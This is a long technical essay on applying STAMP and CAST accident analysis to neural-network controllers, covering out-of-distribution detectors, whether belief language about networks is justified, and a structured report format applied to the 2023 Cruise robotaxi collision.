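### A missing warning as missing feedback

If a network receives an input unlike anything in its training data and nothing warns of this, an analyst might record this as missing feedback. Leveson says that feedback may be missing because designers never included it, and that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. However, feedback in STAMP is information about the controlled process, and whether an image of the road is unfamiliar depends on the network's training as well as on the road.

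The classification is clearest when another controller, such as a safety driver or a monitoring program, supervises the network. The network is then part of that supervisor's controlled process, and a warning that it is working outside its training conditions is feedback about that process. If a safety driver was responsible for taking over in such conditions but had no way to recognise them, the lack of a warning counts as missing feedback.

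The relevant condition for the braking network is the road's grip. If the ice was visible, the image gave adequate feedback about the road, and the network misinterpreted it. A warning could still have prompted the software to slow down, so the system lacked a safeguard. If the ice was invisible, the image looked familiar, and a detector that examined only the image could not have given a useful warning. The missing feedback was a measurement of temperature or grip.

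The warning must also come early enough. At 15 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 30 metres before braking. The car then needs another 57 metres to stop on ice, so the warning has to come about 87 metres before the lorry. An analyst who recommends a warning should state who would receive it, what they would do and how much time they would have.

### How well detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

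Researchers usually test such detectors on image classifiers. The detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags those that score above a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains the two standard measures. AUROC summarises how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images across all thresholds, with 100 for perfect separation and 50 for guessing. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, so lower is better.

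*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares about 20 detectors on a network trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| New classes that differ greatly from the familiar ones | 96 |
| New classes that resemble the familiar ones | 78 |
| Familiar classes with noise, blur or similar corruption | 88 |
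| Familiar classes in newly collected photographs | 59 |
| Average over eight kinds of covariate shift | 72 |

The detectors recognise very different objects well but are much less reliable with subtle changes. The low score for newly collected photographs isn't necessarily a serious weakness, because those photographs may contain little that is visibly new. But an icy road is a familiar kind of scene with a changed surface, so detecting it is more like the harder tests in the table than the easiest one.

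*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could still recognise new classes when noise, blur or weather effects had degraded all the images. On average, the best older detector missed 59 percent of the unfamiliar images (measured by FPR95), while the paper's own method, DART, missed 19 percent. On clean images, the figures were 35 and 16 percent. One older detector, ViM, fell from an AUROC of 88 on clean images to 30 on degraded ones, which is worse than guessing.

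DART keeps a running average of the features of familiar images and another for unfamiliar ones, and scores each new image by its distance from both. In the main tests, half of the images in every batch were unfamiliar, which is unrealistic for a car. Lee and colleagues report that the method remains reliable when only 1 percent are unfamiliar, provided it starts from good averages. When they mixed all five sources of unfamiliar images, its AUROC fell to 68. DART also adapts to changes in weather so that familiar objects don't look unfamiliar in new conditions. This helps it recognise new objects, but could be a disadvantage in a system that should warn about a frozen road.

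*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. Most detectors measure whether the network's features are unusual or whether the network is uncertain which label to choose, and neither is the same as whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because the network had never needed to distinguish the two, and a standard detector achieved an AUROC of only 54.

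The braking network could have the same problem. If every training road had about the same grip, learning features that distinguish ice from asphalt would not have reduced the network's training error. The gap in the training data that made its stopping distance wrong could therefore also prevent a detector based on its features from detecting the ice. Lee and colleagues' results show that features often separate new classes, so Li and colleagues' objection doesn't rule out useful detectors. But even DART missed 69 percent of the unfamiliar images in its hardest ImageNet test.

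False alarms are another problem. A detector with a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images wrongly flags the other 5 percent, so a car that processes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 65 percent of those, only about one alarm in 80 is correct. Software can wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but this takes time, and successive images are so similar that the same mistake may recur.

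After a crash, an investigator can run an out-of-distribution detector on the recorded images, but a high score doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the crash. The network may have predicted stopping distances correctly for many other images with similar scores. The investigator can learn more by replacing the ice in the recorded images with dry asphalt and leaving everything else unchanged. If the network predicts a stopping distance of 16 metres for both versions, it did not distinguish the two surfaces.

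## Writing about a network's beliefs without anthropomorphism

If a braking network predicts the same stopping distance on ice as on dry asphalt, the shortest way to report the error is to say the car "believed" the road was dry. Texts on STAMP use this word for every kind of controller. In ordinary software it usually refers to a value an engineer can look up, but in a trained network it may refer to something nobody has found, and readers will still take it as an explanation.

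### Belief language in STAMP

Leveson writes in her 2026 paper that controllers act on "their beliefs about the current state of the system". Leveson and Thomas's handbook defines process models as a controller's "internal beliefs". On a teaching slide, Thomas puts the label "Process model (beliefs)" beside managers, human operators and automated controllers, and adds that "all controllers form beliefs". In her 2011 book, Leveson uses the verb "think" for three accidents in a row. The Mars Polar Lander software "thought" the spacecraft had landed, the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the ferry's doors were closed, and the pilots near Cali thought "R" stood for a nearby radio beacon.

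One reason for this shared vocabulary is that older models, which describe accidents as chains of failures, leave out reasoning and decision-making, as Thomas points out. Using one word for people and machines also lets analysts treat both in the same diagram. According to Leveson's 2026 paper, companies have found that the common model helps human-factors experts and software engineers communicate.

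The word also did little harm when it referred to a named variable. "The software thought the spacecraft had landed" is short for "the program had stored a touchdown signal while the spacecraft was still descending". Nobody would conclude from "thought" that the software could have doubted the signal.

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas also look for the cause of a belief. In one scenario, the autobrake gives no brake command after touchdown because it "incorrectly believes" that the aircraft is still in the air. They first leave the scenario open and ask why this would happen. They then add possible reasons why no touchdown indication arrived, such as a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal or conflicting signals during a crosswind landing. Engineers would need a different repair for each.

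In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI systems in a guideline called PHASE, which keeps the wording that process models represent a controller's "internal beliefs". They developed PHASE on three cases: a formula that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that chooses insulin doses, and programs that turn text into images. They suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent's process model could be a map of the environment and its control algorithm a reward model.

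An analyst should be careful with both suggestions. Many such agents have no explicit map, so the analyst might write down what the agent should contain rather than what it does. A reward model often only scores the agent's behaviour during training, and afterwards the policy alone turns readings into doses. Rismani and colleagues also report that the people they consulted had little insight into what the models had learned internally, which is where an analyst would have to look for the "beliefs".

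### The case against the word

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers for this kind of naming, such as calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. Ireson-Paine explains that such names describe what programmers would like a program to do, not what it does.

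Researchers name a neural network's internal quantities only after training it, when they train a probe or label a feature, but McDermott's test still works. Suppose an investigator finds a direction in the braking network's activations and calls it "believes the road is dry". Under the neutral name D17, the finding might be that D17 is high on most dry roads and low on most icy ones, that it was high before the crash, and that lowering it makes the car brake earlier. This is a good explanation under either name.

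If the investigator knows only that the car braked late, "D17 was high" is an empty statement because nothing identifies D17. "The network believed the road was dry" is just as empty, because the investigator inferred the belief from the late braking it is supposed to explain. But it sounds like a finding, and a reader who accepts it as one has no reason to ask what the camera recorded, which roads the training data contained, or why the company sold the car in a cold city.

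Other critics doubt that some networks can have beliefs at all. In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare-bones language model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote this argument and reject it because, in their view, it wrongly infers how a system works from what training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so was useful. A language model might similarly track the truth because that helps it predict text.

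The reply succeeds, but it establishes only a possibility. Training a driving network to imitate steering doesn't settle whether the network represents cyclists, so investigators have to examine the network to find out. Some sceptics also ask whether a language model's words refer to anything in the world. Herrmann and Levinstein set that question aside, and an investigator can too, because a brake command has the same effect either way.

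Belief language can also draw attention away from the people who designed a system. In "the car decided not to brake", the car is the subject and no engineer appears. In the Tempe crash, Uber had programmed the one-second pause before hard braking, so a report should name Uber when it describes the pause.

Rismani and colleagues consider a case in which the sepsis warning system contributes to a misdiagnosis. The data team may have left out a relevant kind of disturbance because it received no feedback from the model team, the developers may have trained the model poorly, the clinician may have misunderstood the alarm, or several of these problems may have combined. "The system believed the baby was healthy" is compatible with all of these causes and does not help anyone choose a repair. It is especially unhelpful here because the model is a linear regression, a weighted sum whose terms an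 engineer can read.

There is some experimental evidence that wording affects judgements of responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how humanlike the system seemed, which affected how people divided credit and responsibility among those involved. This gives investigators a reason to choose their words with care, although the experiment concerned art and doesn't show how large the effect would be in a report on a fatal crash.

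### What remains of CAST's question

Investigators using CAST ask why an action made sense to a person at the time. This helps them avoid hindsight bias and look for conditions that an organisation can change. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, for example, the operators kept heating a reactor that was already too hot. Leveson explains that they had no training in starting up the plant and that the control system, which engineers had configured for normal operation, was little help. Operators without the necessary experience had written the work instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them.

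Nothing makes sense to a network in this way. Its weights and inputs determine its output, apart from any random choice built into it. An investigator can still ask which inputs and what training made the unsafe output likely. The table shows how each part of the question changes.

| Question about a person | Question an investigator can ask instead |
|---|---|
| What information did the operator have? | What input did the network receive, and what did that input leave out? |
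| What had experience taught the operator to expect? | Which training examples or rewards favoured this output? |
| Was the operator under pressure? | Were the developers under pressure when they trained or approved the network? |
| What was the operator paying attention to? | Which parts of the input change the output? |
| What did the operator understand? | Which quantities does the network represent, and how does it use them? |

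An investigator can ask almost the same questions about a network's inputs and training as about a human operator's. For the braking network, the investigator would find that the image showed ice but every training image showed dry asphalt, so training never penalised a prediction of 16 metres for an icy road. This explains the output about as well as the lack of start-up training explains the operators' decisions at Moerdijk.

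An operator may rush a restart because the plant is behind schedule, but such motives do not explain a network's behaviour. The network's reward function may favour speed over caution, in which case the investigator should ask the developers why they designed it that way. Leveson notes that investigators using a control-based analysis could have asked Moerdijk's designers why they made their decisions. Investigators can likewise interview a network's developers, but not the network itself. A driving model's written reasoning is no substitute for an interview, because the model may compute its path without using the text.

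"Attention" is particularly confusing because it is also a technical term. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that attention in a language model is the mechanism that moves information from earlier words to later ones. Many driving models contain a similar mechanism. The sentence "the network's attention was not on the pedestrian" might therefore refer to a measured value or suggest that the network was distracted. The operator in Tempe was looking down and could have looked up. A typical perception network has no comparable lapse, because it runs the same calculation on every image. To find out whether the pedestrian influenced the output, investigators can remove the pedestrian from the image and run the network again.

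The word "understanding" is harder to replace, because it implies that someone who learns a fact will apply it to related situations. If the Moerdijk operators had learned that the catalyst could react with ethylbenzene, they would probably have taken more care with every step that involved both. Engineers have to test whether a braking network retrained on ice also predicts longer stopping distances on wet leaves, because they can't assume it will.

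CAST's question also tends to excuse the person it concerns, often rightly. If investigators conclude that an output "made sense to the network", they may partly excuse the developers too, without examining their decisions. Investigators should also ask what the developers knew about the training data and the tests when they approved the network.

### The case for belief language

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing machines in terms of beliefs, an approach he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can usually predict its next move better by assuming that it wants to win and asking which move would help than by studying its circuits or program. Dennett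 held that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations, and that there is no further hidden fact about whether it has them.

An as-if description such as "The car behaves as if the road were dry" is short and applies to cars with quite different software. Engineers can also test it, since it implies that the car should brake too late on other icy roads.

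However, this approach has a serious weakness in accident investigation, because the observer has to assume what the system wants and that it acts sensibly on its beliefs, and after an accident both assumptions are in doubt. When the simulated mouse in Mini and colleagues' maze runs to the corner, an observer who assumes that it wants cheese will conclude that it believes the cheese is there. This conclusion predicts the route correctly, but it could be wrong because the network had channels that tracked the cheese.

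Dennett could reply that observing the mouse in more mazes would have favoured a different description, in which it wants to reach the corner. This is fair when researchers can run hundreds of tests. But in an accident investigation, a description inferred from a single log should remain a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards

Herrmann and Levinstein defend belief language differently, by describing what an investigator would have to find inside a language model to justify it. The usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on a model. A researcher can, for example, offer a person a dollar if a statement turns out to be true, but a language model cannot receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and change every internal value of a model, which they cannot do with a brain.

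They propose four standards for a belief-like representation. Each is a matter of degree, and they think belief language would probably not be very useful for a model in which no representation meets them.

**Accuracy.** The values researchers read from the representation should mostly be true, at least on questions the model can be expected to get right. Otherwise they could not help explain the model's success. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties often coincide with truth in a dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The original data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

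The representation should be coherent, meaning that it gives compatible answers to related questions. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negations of both as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence is not enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of the truth.

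**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects. If a probe works for cities but not for numbers, it can't show what the model represents about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for "true" can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They regard this standard as partly practical, since better tools might reveal a consistent pattern that simple probes miss.

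**Use.** The model should use the representation to produce its output. In one of their examples, someone who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's internal representation of the statement that umbrellas keep people dry, so that the statement is represented as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the representation. The test is harder to interpret when the model's goal is unknown, because accurate information would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but they would use it differently.

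A quantity included in a network's process model must track the world, and the network must use it. These two conditions correspond closely to accuracy and use. Coherence and uniformity are additional requirements for belief. A thermostat's stored temperature belongs to its process model although it has no logical connections to other statements and covers only one subject. An investigator can therefore establish a process-model flaw without showing that the controller had a belief.

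### Two networks tested against the standards

The standards concern sentences, so an investigator has to adapt them for networks that process images. A hypothetical perception network gives every object a pedestrian score between 0 and 1, and a planner uses the score to decide whether to brake. In daylight, the score is above 0.5 for 960 of 1,000 pedestrians and 20 of 1,000 other objects. On unlit roads at night, it is above 0.5 for 610 of 1,000 pedestrians.

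The network is accurate by day and much less accurate at night. To test its coherence, the investigator needs to choose a test carefully. The scores for "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" always add up to 1, but this is not evidence of what the network learned if its last step forces them to. A better test is to mirror the image, which should hardly change the score. If the network also estimates distances, the investigator can check them against the car's movement. When the car approaches a standing pedestrian at 10 metres per second, an estimate of 30 metres should fall to about 25 metres after half a second.

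The difference between day and night counts against uniformity. A probe of an earlier layer might still detect the pedestrians at night, but this would not help the planner, which receives only the final score. The investigator can easily establish use by changing the score in the log and running the planner again.

For a crash in daylight, this network does fairly well on all four standards, provided it passes the coherence tests. For a crash at night, "it believed there was no pedestrian" would have much weaker support. But "the pedestrian score was 0.08 with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead" is equally accurate in both cases and more informative to an engineer.

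A vehicle's controller clearly also needs consistency over time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this but leave it out of their four standards, because they consider it too early to require it of language models. The list of classes the software in Tempe assigned to Elaine Herzberg, with the time of each, describes the problem exactly. It would be odd to say instead that the software kept changing its mind about her.

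The maze network is a useful test case for policy networks because it chooses moves directly and has no object list. It does well on accuracy, since some of its channels tracked the cheese. Changing those channels often changed its moves, which is direct evidence of use. Each maze contains one piece of cheese, so an investigator could test coherence by checking whether the channels mark only one place at a time. The evidence for uniformity comes only from mazes, so it doesn't show how the channels would respond in another kind of environment.

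The results on accuracy and use justify saying that the network represented the cheese's position and used it to choose moves. Saying that the network "believed" the cheese was there would add a claim about coherence, which the investigator has not tested and does not need to make.

The investigator does not need the word "belief" for the perception network, because they can quote its score instead. The word would be more convenient for a policy network, which has no labelled value to quote, but the investigator would have to do much more work to justify it.

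### Rules for wording

Under the rule in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts describe an unsafe control action by the true state of the system. They would write that the autobrake brakes "during normal takeoff", not "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The second version assumes a cause before anyone has looked for one. Engineers also derive safety requirements from these statements, and the second version produces a poor one. "The autobrake must not brake when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" would permit braking during takeoff for any other reason, such as a fault in the control algorithm.

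A description of a network's belief should give the quantity, the network's value for it, the true value and the evidence, so that readers can check both values and dispute either one. For the icy road, an investigator could write: "The network predicted a stopping distance of 16 metres, according to the log. The car needed 57 metres, according to a braking test on the same surface."

The verb in a claim about a network should be one that the evidence supports. If a value is in a log, "output" or "stored" is enough. If a probe found the value and nobody has tested whether the network uses it, the sentence should mention the probe, as in "A probe read 'no cyclist' from the activations." If probe and intervention tests both succeed, the investigator can write that the network "represented" the quantity and used it. If only inputs and outputs are available, the report should compare them, for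 example by saying that the network gave the same command with and without the cyclist. "Saw", "knew" and "realised" raise the same questions as "believed".

**Sentences about people's decisions should have those people as the subject.** Developers choose training data, thresholds and rewards, and managers decide where a car may drive. A report can say that these people "believed" or "expected" something, but that claim also needs evidence, such as interviews, emails or test plans.

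A sentence about the wrong value a network represented should be followed by one explaining why it represented that value. In the handbook's autobrake scenario, for example, the wrong belief is followed by its cause, the missing touchdown indication.

The table applies these rules to sentences that might appear in a draft report. The details are hypothetical, except those about Tempe.

| Before | After |
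|---|---|
| The car didn't brake because it believed the road was clear. | The car gave no brake command with a cyclist 14 metres ahead. The logged object list contained no cyclist. |
| The network was confused by the low sun. | The pedestrian score was 0.31 in the recorded image. It rose to 0.92 when investigators removed the glare. |
| The network ignored the pedestrian. | The network gave the same steering and braking commands after investigators removed the pedestrian from the image. |
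| The car decided to wait before braking. | Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking. |
| The robot wanted the cup, not the bowl. | The robot fetched the cup although the instruction named the bowl. In training, every instruction for this scene had named the cup. |
| The drone thought the air was still. | In a crosswind of 9 metres per second, the drone gave the same commands as in still air. Its sensors did not measure wind or drift. |

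The revised sentences are longer, and a summary for the public may need something simpler. For the first example, "The software did not detect the cyclist" could work, depending on what the investigators found. That wording would be wrong if the software had detected the cyclist but discarded the detection because of a threshold.

Belief language is still useful in an STPA workshop, before an accident. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider a controller's beliefs about current and previous states, the effects of earlier actions, what will happen next, and what other controllers are doing. A team can ask what the braking network would have to "believe" for a late brake command to be right. The answers might be that the road has good grip, that the lorry is moving away, or that the driver is about to brake. For each answer, the team can then name a quantity that the developers should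 log or test, such as the predicted stopping distance, the lorry's estimated speed or the brake pedal's position.

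## Recording a process-model finding in an accident report

An accident report may contain findings about a dozen controllers, and readers need the same information about each. If investigators record every process-model finding in the same format, readers can compare the findings and notice missing evidence.

### The fields of an entry

CAST analysts who follow the MIT OpenCourseWare notes list four things for each component of the control structure: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context that explains them, and the process-model flaws that contributed. Under the project instructions for the same course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016), students look for these flaws by asking what the controllers "believe about the system that explains their actions", whether the controllers are software, operators, managers or organisations. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis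 based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019), describes similar steps and adds that investigators write down unanswered questions as they go.

The MIT notes apply the format to Comair Flight 5191, which in 2006 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, one too short for the aircraft. One process-model flaw is that the crew "believed they were on runway 22", and the context includes darkness, an outdated airport chart and two runways that looked very similar from the aircraft. This needs little explanation because readers know what it means for a pilot to mistake one runway for another. If an analyst writes the same kind of sentence about a network, readers can't tell whether it comes from a log, a probe or a guess.

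The entry proposed here therefore divides CAST's process-model item into separate fields:

1. Unsafe control action: what the controller did or failed to do, in its real context.
2. True state: the relevant condition of the process at that moment.
3. State the controller used: the value or assumption on which the action depended.
4. Evidence: how the investigator knows this value and its effect.
5. Route: how the value became wrong.
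6. Rival explanation: the best account that doesn't rely on a wrong process model.
7. Design decision: the choice by people that allowed the mismatch to cause harm.

Each entry covers one unsafe control action by one controller. If investigators can't fill a field, they should write "not established" and name the evidence they lack.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

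Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the taxi's behaviour. The times in the table come from Exponent and are measured from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
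| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, with the taxi about 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
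| 5.8 | Differences between the wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

After a collision, the software either kept the taxi in place or made it pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on what the taxi had hit, where the impact was on the vehicle, and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment the lidar sensors had a view of only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The track placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, so the software registered a side impact and made the taxi pull over.

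The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end. But the software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

| Field | Entry for the Cruise taxi |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The software commanded the taxi to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. |
| True state | The front of the taxi had hit her, and she lay beneath it. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. |
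| State the controller used | A side impact, and a position that was not an acceptable stopping place. |
| Evidence | Exponent reviewed the taxi's logged data frame by frame and compared it with the video. |
| Route | The lidar had a poor view of her, so her tracked position was wrong. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs, but the software did not track them. The map error existed before the collision. |
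| Rival explanation | The control algorithm let the taxi move off after hitting a person without checking where the person was. |
| Design decision | Cruise relied on object tracks to locate impacts, and let the taxi pull over without approval from a remote operator. |

Exponent found that the software's repeated loss of the classification "pedestrian" did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a person. The error that mattered here was in the pedestrian's position, unlike in the Tempe crash, where changes of class disrupted the predicted path.

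The rival explanation in the table, a flawed control algorithm, is harder to dismiss. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, although its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He argues that the software should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move again. A person hit by the side of a vehicle may also end up near its wheels, so the rule of moving off after a side impact would have been questionable even if the software had classified the impact correctly. A report on this accident should therefore record both a process-model flaw and a control-algorithm flaw.

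Exponent calls the registered side impact the "root cause" of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. But according to its description, correcting either value would apparently have kept the taxi still. If the taxi had registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map it would already have been in an acceptable place. An entry that lists both values without ranking them fits the evidence better and makes it less likely that someone will fix only one.

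The software never registered the person under the taxi. The taxi stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check on wheel movement limited the harm even though the process model was still wrong.

### Checking the published figures

The published accounts describe the same main events but differ on some details. Cruise wrote in its recall report that the taxi "braked aggressively" but still hit the pedestrian. By Exponent's speed figures, the taxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph at contact, and Koopman notes that the hard braking came afterwards.

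Exponent also concludes that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. The late braking is a different unsafe control action from the pull-over, so it needs its own entry.

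A contractor's account from the scene is compatible with the logged distance of 20 feet. The contractor found traces of the injury two to three car lengths from where the taxi finally stopped, or roughly 27 to 41 feet for a car of this size. Besides the 20 feet, the taxi travelled about 24 feet while braking after the first contact, a figure calculated from its speed and stopping time. The traces therefore lie within the total of about 44 feet.

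Readers should also know who paid for the evidence. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise data that it could not guarantee was complete. The public version of its report redacts long passages, including much of the analysis of what happened after the impact. The logged values are still good evidence, but outsiders have to trust Exponent's interpretation of them.

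### Grades of evidence

A process-model finding claims that the controller used a certain value and that this value helped cause the unsafe control action. These two claims need different evidence. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) explains that an error in one component often has no clear connection to a collision. For example, an object detector may make a mistake about something too far away to affect emergency braking. An investigator who finds such a mistake in a log has established only the first claim.

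The table grades five kinds of evidence separately for each claim.

| Evidence | What state did the controller use? | Did this state affect the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged variable | Strong | Weak, unless the code shows how the controller used it |
| Replay of recorded inputs | Strong for variables missing from the log, if the replay reproduces the action | Weak, with the same exception |
| Replay with one feature changed | Weak if the feature is part of the input | Strong for the feature that was changed |
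| Probe | Moderate, if the probe works in similar conditions | Weak without a change to the activations |
| Behaviour alone | Weak, because several states may fit | Weak |

No single row is best for both claims. A log can show that the software registered a side impact, and a replay with only that value changed can show whether the taxi would have stayed where it was. Entries should combine at least two kinds of evidence.

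Researchers are beginning to automate the kind of tests in the third row. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for the causes of automated-driving accidents by varying both the physical scene and the software. Its example is a Tesla that braked because its software recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. In a replay, an investigator could remove the sign from the billboard and check whether the car still braked.

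Cruise ran simulations and developed an update to the collision software, and it states that the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with this update. This supports the conclusion that the old collision software mattered, but the update may have changed several rules at once. Two narrower replays would be more informative, one with only "side" changed to "front" and the other with only the map corrected. If the taxi stayed still in both, that would confirm that each error was necessary for the pull-over.

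### The same outcome with an end-to-end network

A hypothetical taxi has a single policy network that receives camera and lidar data and outputs steering, braking and drive commands. The network has no object list, no map and no variable for the location of an impact. The taxi hits a pedestrian in the same way, stops, and then pulls forward with her underneath. The log contains every input and command, and the manufacturer gives investigators the network's weights. The results in the table are also hypothetical.

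| Field | Entry for the imagined network | Compared with the Cruise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The network commanded the taxi forward with a pedestrian underneath it. | Equally strong |
| True state | The front of the taxi had hit her, and she lay beneath it. | Equally strong |
| State the controller used | Not established. A probe for "person under the vehicle" read "absent". | Weaker: a probe reading instead of a logged value |
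| Evidence | A replay reproduced the command. Removing her legs from the side camera's images did not change it. | Strong for the inputs, weak for the internal state |
| Route | The images showed her legs. It is not established why the network did not respond to them. | Partly empty |
| Rival explanation | The network may have represented the person and moved anyway, because training rewarded it for clearing the lane. | Much harder to rule out |
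| Design decision | The developers trained the network without scenes of people under vehicles, and let it move after an impact without approval. | Equally strong, if the developers kept records |

The investigator can fill in the fields about the outside world and the developers' choices with as much confidence as before, but no longer has the main content for the field on the state the controller used. The investigator can't copy "side impact" from the Cruise entry, because nothing suggests that this network distinguished impacts by their location. The network might have represented a clear road, a person who had moved away, or nothing about the person at all.

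The test with the legs removed shows that the network's command did not depend on them. To narrow down the reason, investigators could replay an ordinary stop with a person standing in full view in front of the taxi. If the network keeps the taxi still, it responds to people it can easily detect, and a missing representation becomes a better explanation for the accident. If it drives the taxi forward, the rule it learned is probably at fault. Neither result is conclusive, since a network might have learned to keep the taxi still for people in front of it without learning anything about people underneath.

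Some of the empty fields could have been filled in if the developers had planned for an investigation. They could have trained the network to give a second output, such as the probability that a person is within a metre of the vehicle or under it, and logged the result. Investigators would still have to test whether the drive command depended on that output, but they would have a recorded estimate to start from. A conventional program could also use the estimate to keep the taxi stopped.

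### Whose model was wrong

Several controllers can have wrong process models in the same accident, so the report needs a separate entry for each. In the analysis of Flight 5191, the crew thought they were on runway 22. Their airline assumed that a recorded airport broadcast would tell crews about local changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration thought only the largest airports needed improved taxiway markings. Each of these beliefs explains a different unsafe control action and leads to a different recommendation.

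In the Cruise collision, the people closest to the software were the remote assistance operators, contractors in Arizona who could connect to a taxi after an incident. Megan France's *Engineering for Humans* (2017), an extension of STPA for human controllers, helps separate their process model from the software's. France distinguishes people's beliefs about a process's state, behavior and environment, and also asks how they update these beliefs and choose an action.

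The operators could not have prevented the pull-over, because the taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. They might have been able to end it sooner, depending on what they understood and were allowed to do. Using France's categories, an investigator would ask whether they knew that the taxi was moving again, whether they expected it to wait for them, and whether they realised that the pedestrian was underneath.

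The evidence on these questions is poor. A Cruise employee interviewed the operators eight and ten days after the collision. According to the notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could see and hear bumps, while another saw the taxi already pulling over. Koopman infers that the team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. But neither remark mentions a person underneath, and the first doesn't match Exponent's reconstruction, in which the pedestrian landed face down on the road before the taxi reached her. Quinn Emanuel could not resolve this because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply.

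The operators' entry should therefore read "not established" for the state they used. Investigators can replay a network's inputs months later if they have kept the weights and the log. But they should interview operators within hours, because memories change.

The developers were also controllers, since they chose how the taxi would respond to a collision. They based that choice on their own model of the operating conditions, such as which collisions would occur and what the sensors would show. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the purpose and criteria of the pull-over, but the public version of its report omits the details. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They said this after the accident, so it is only weak evidence of what the developers assumed beforehand.

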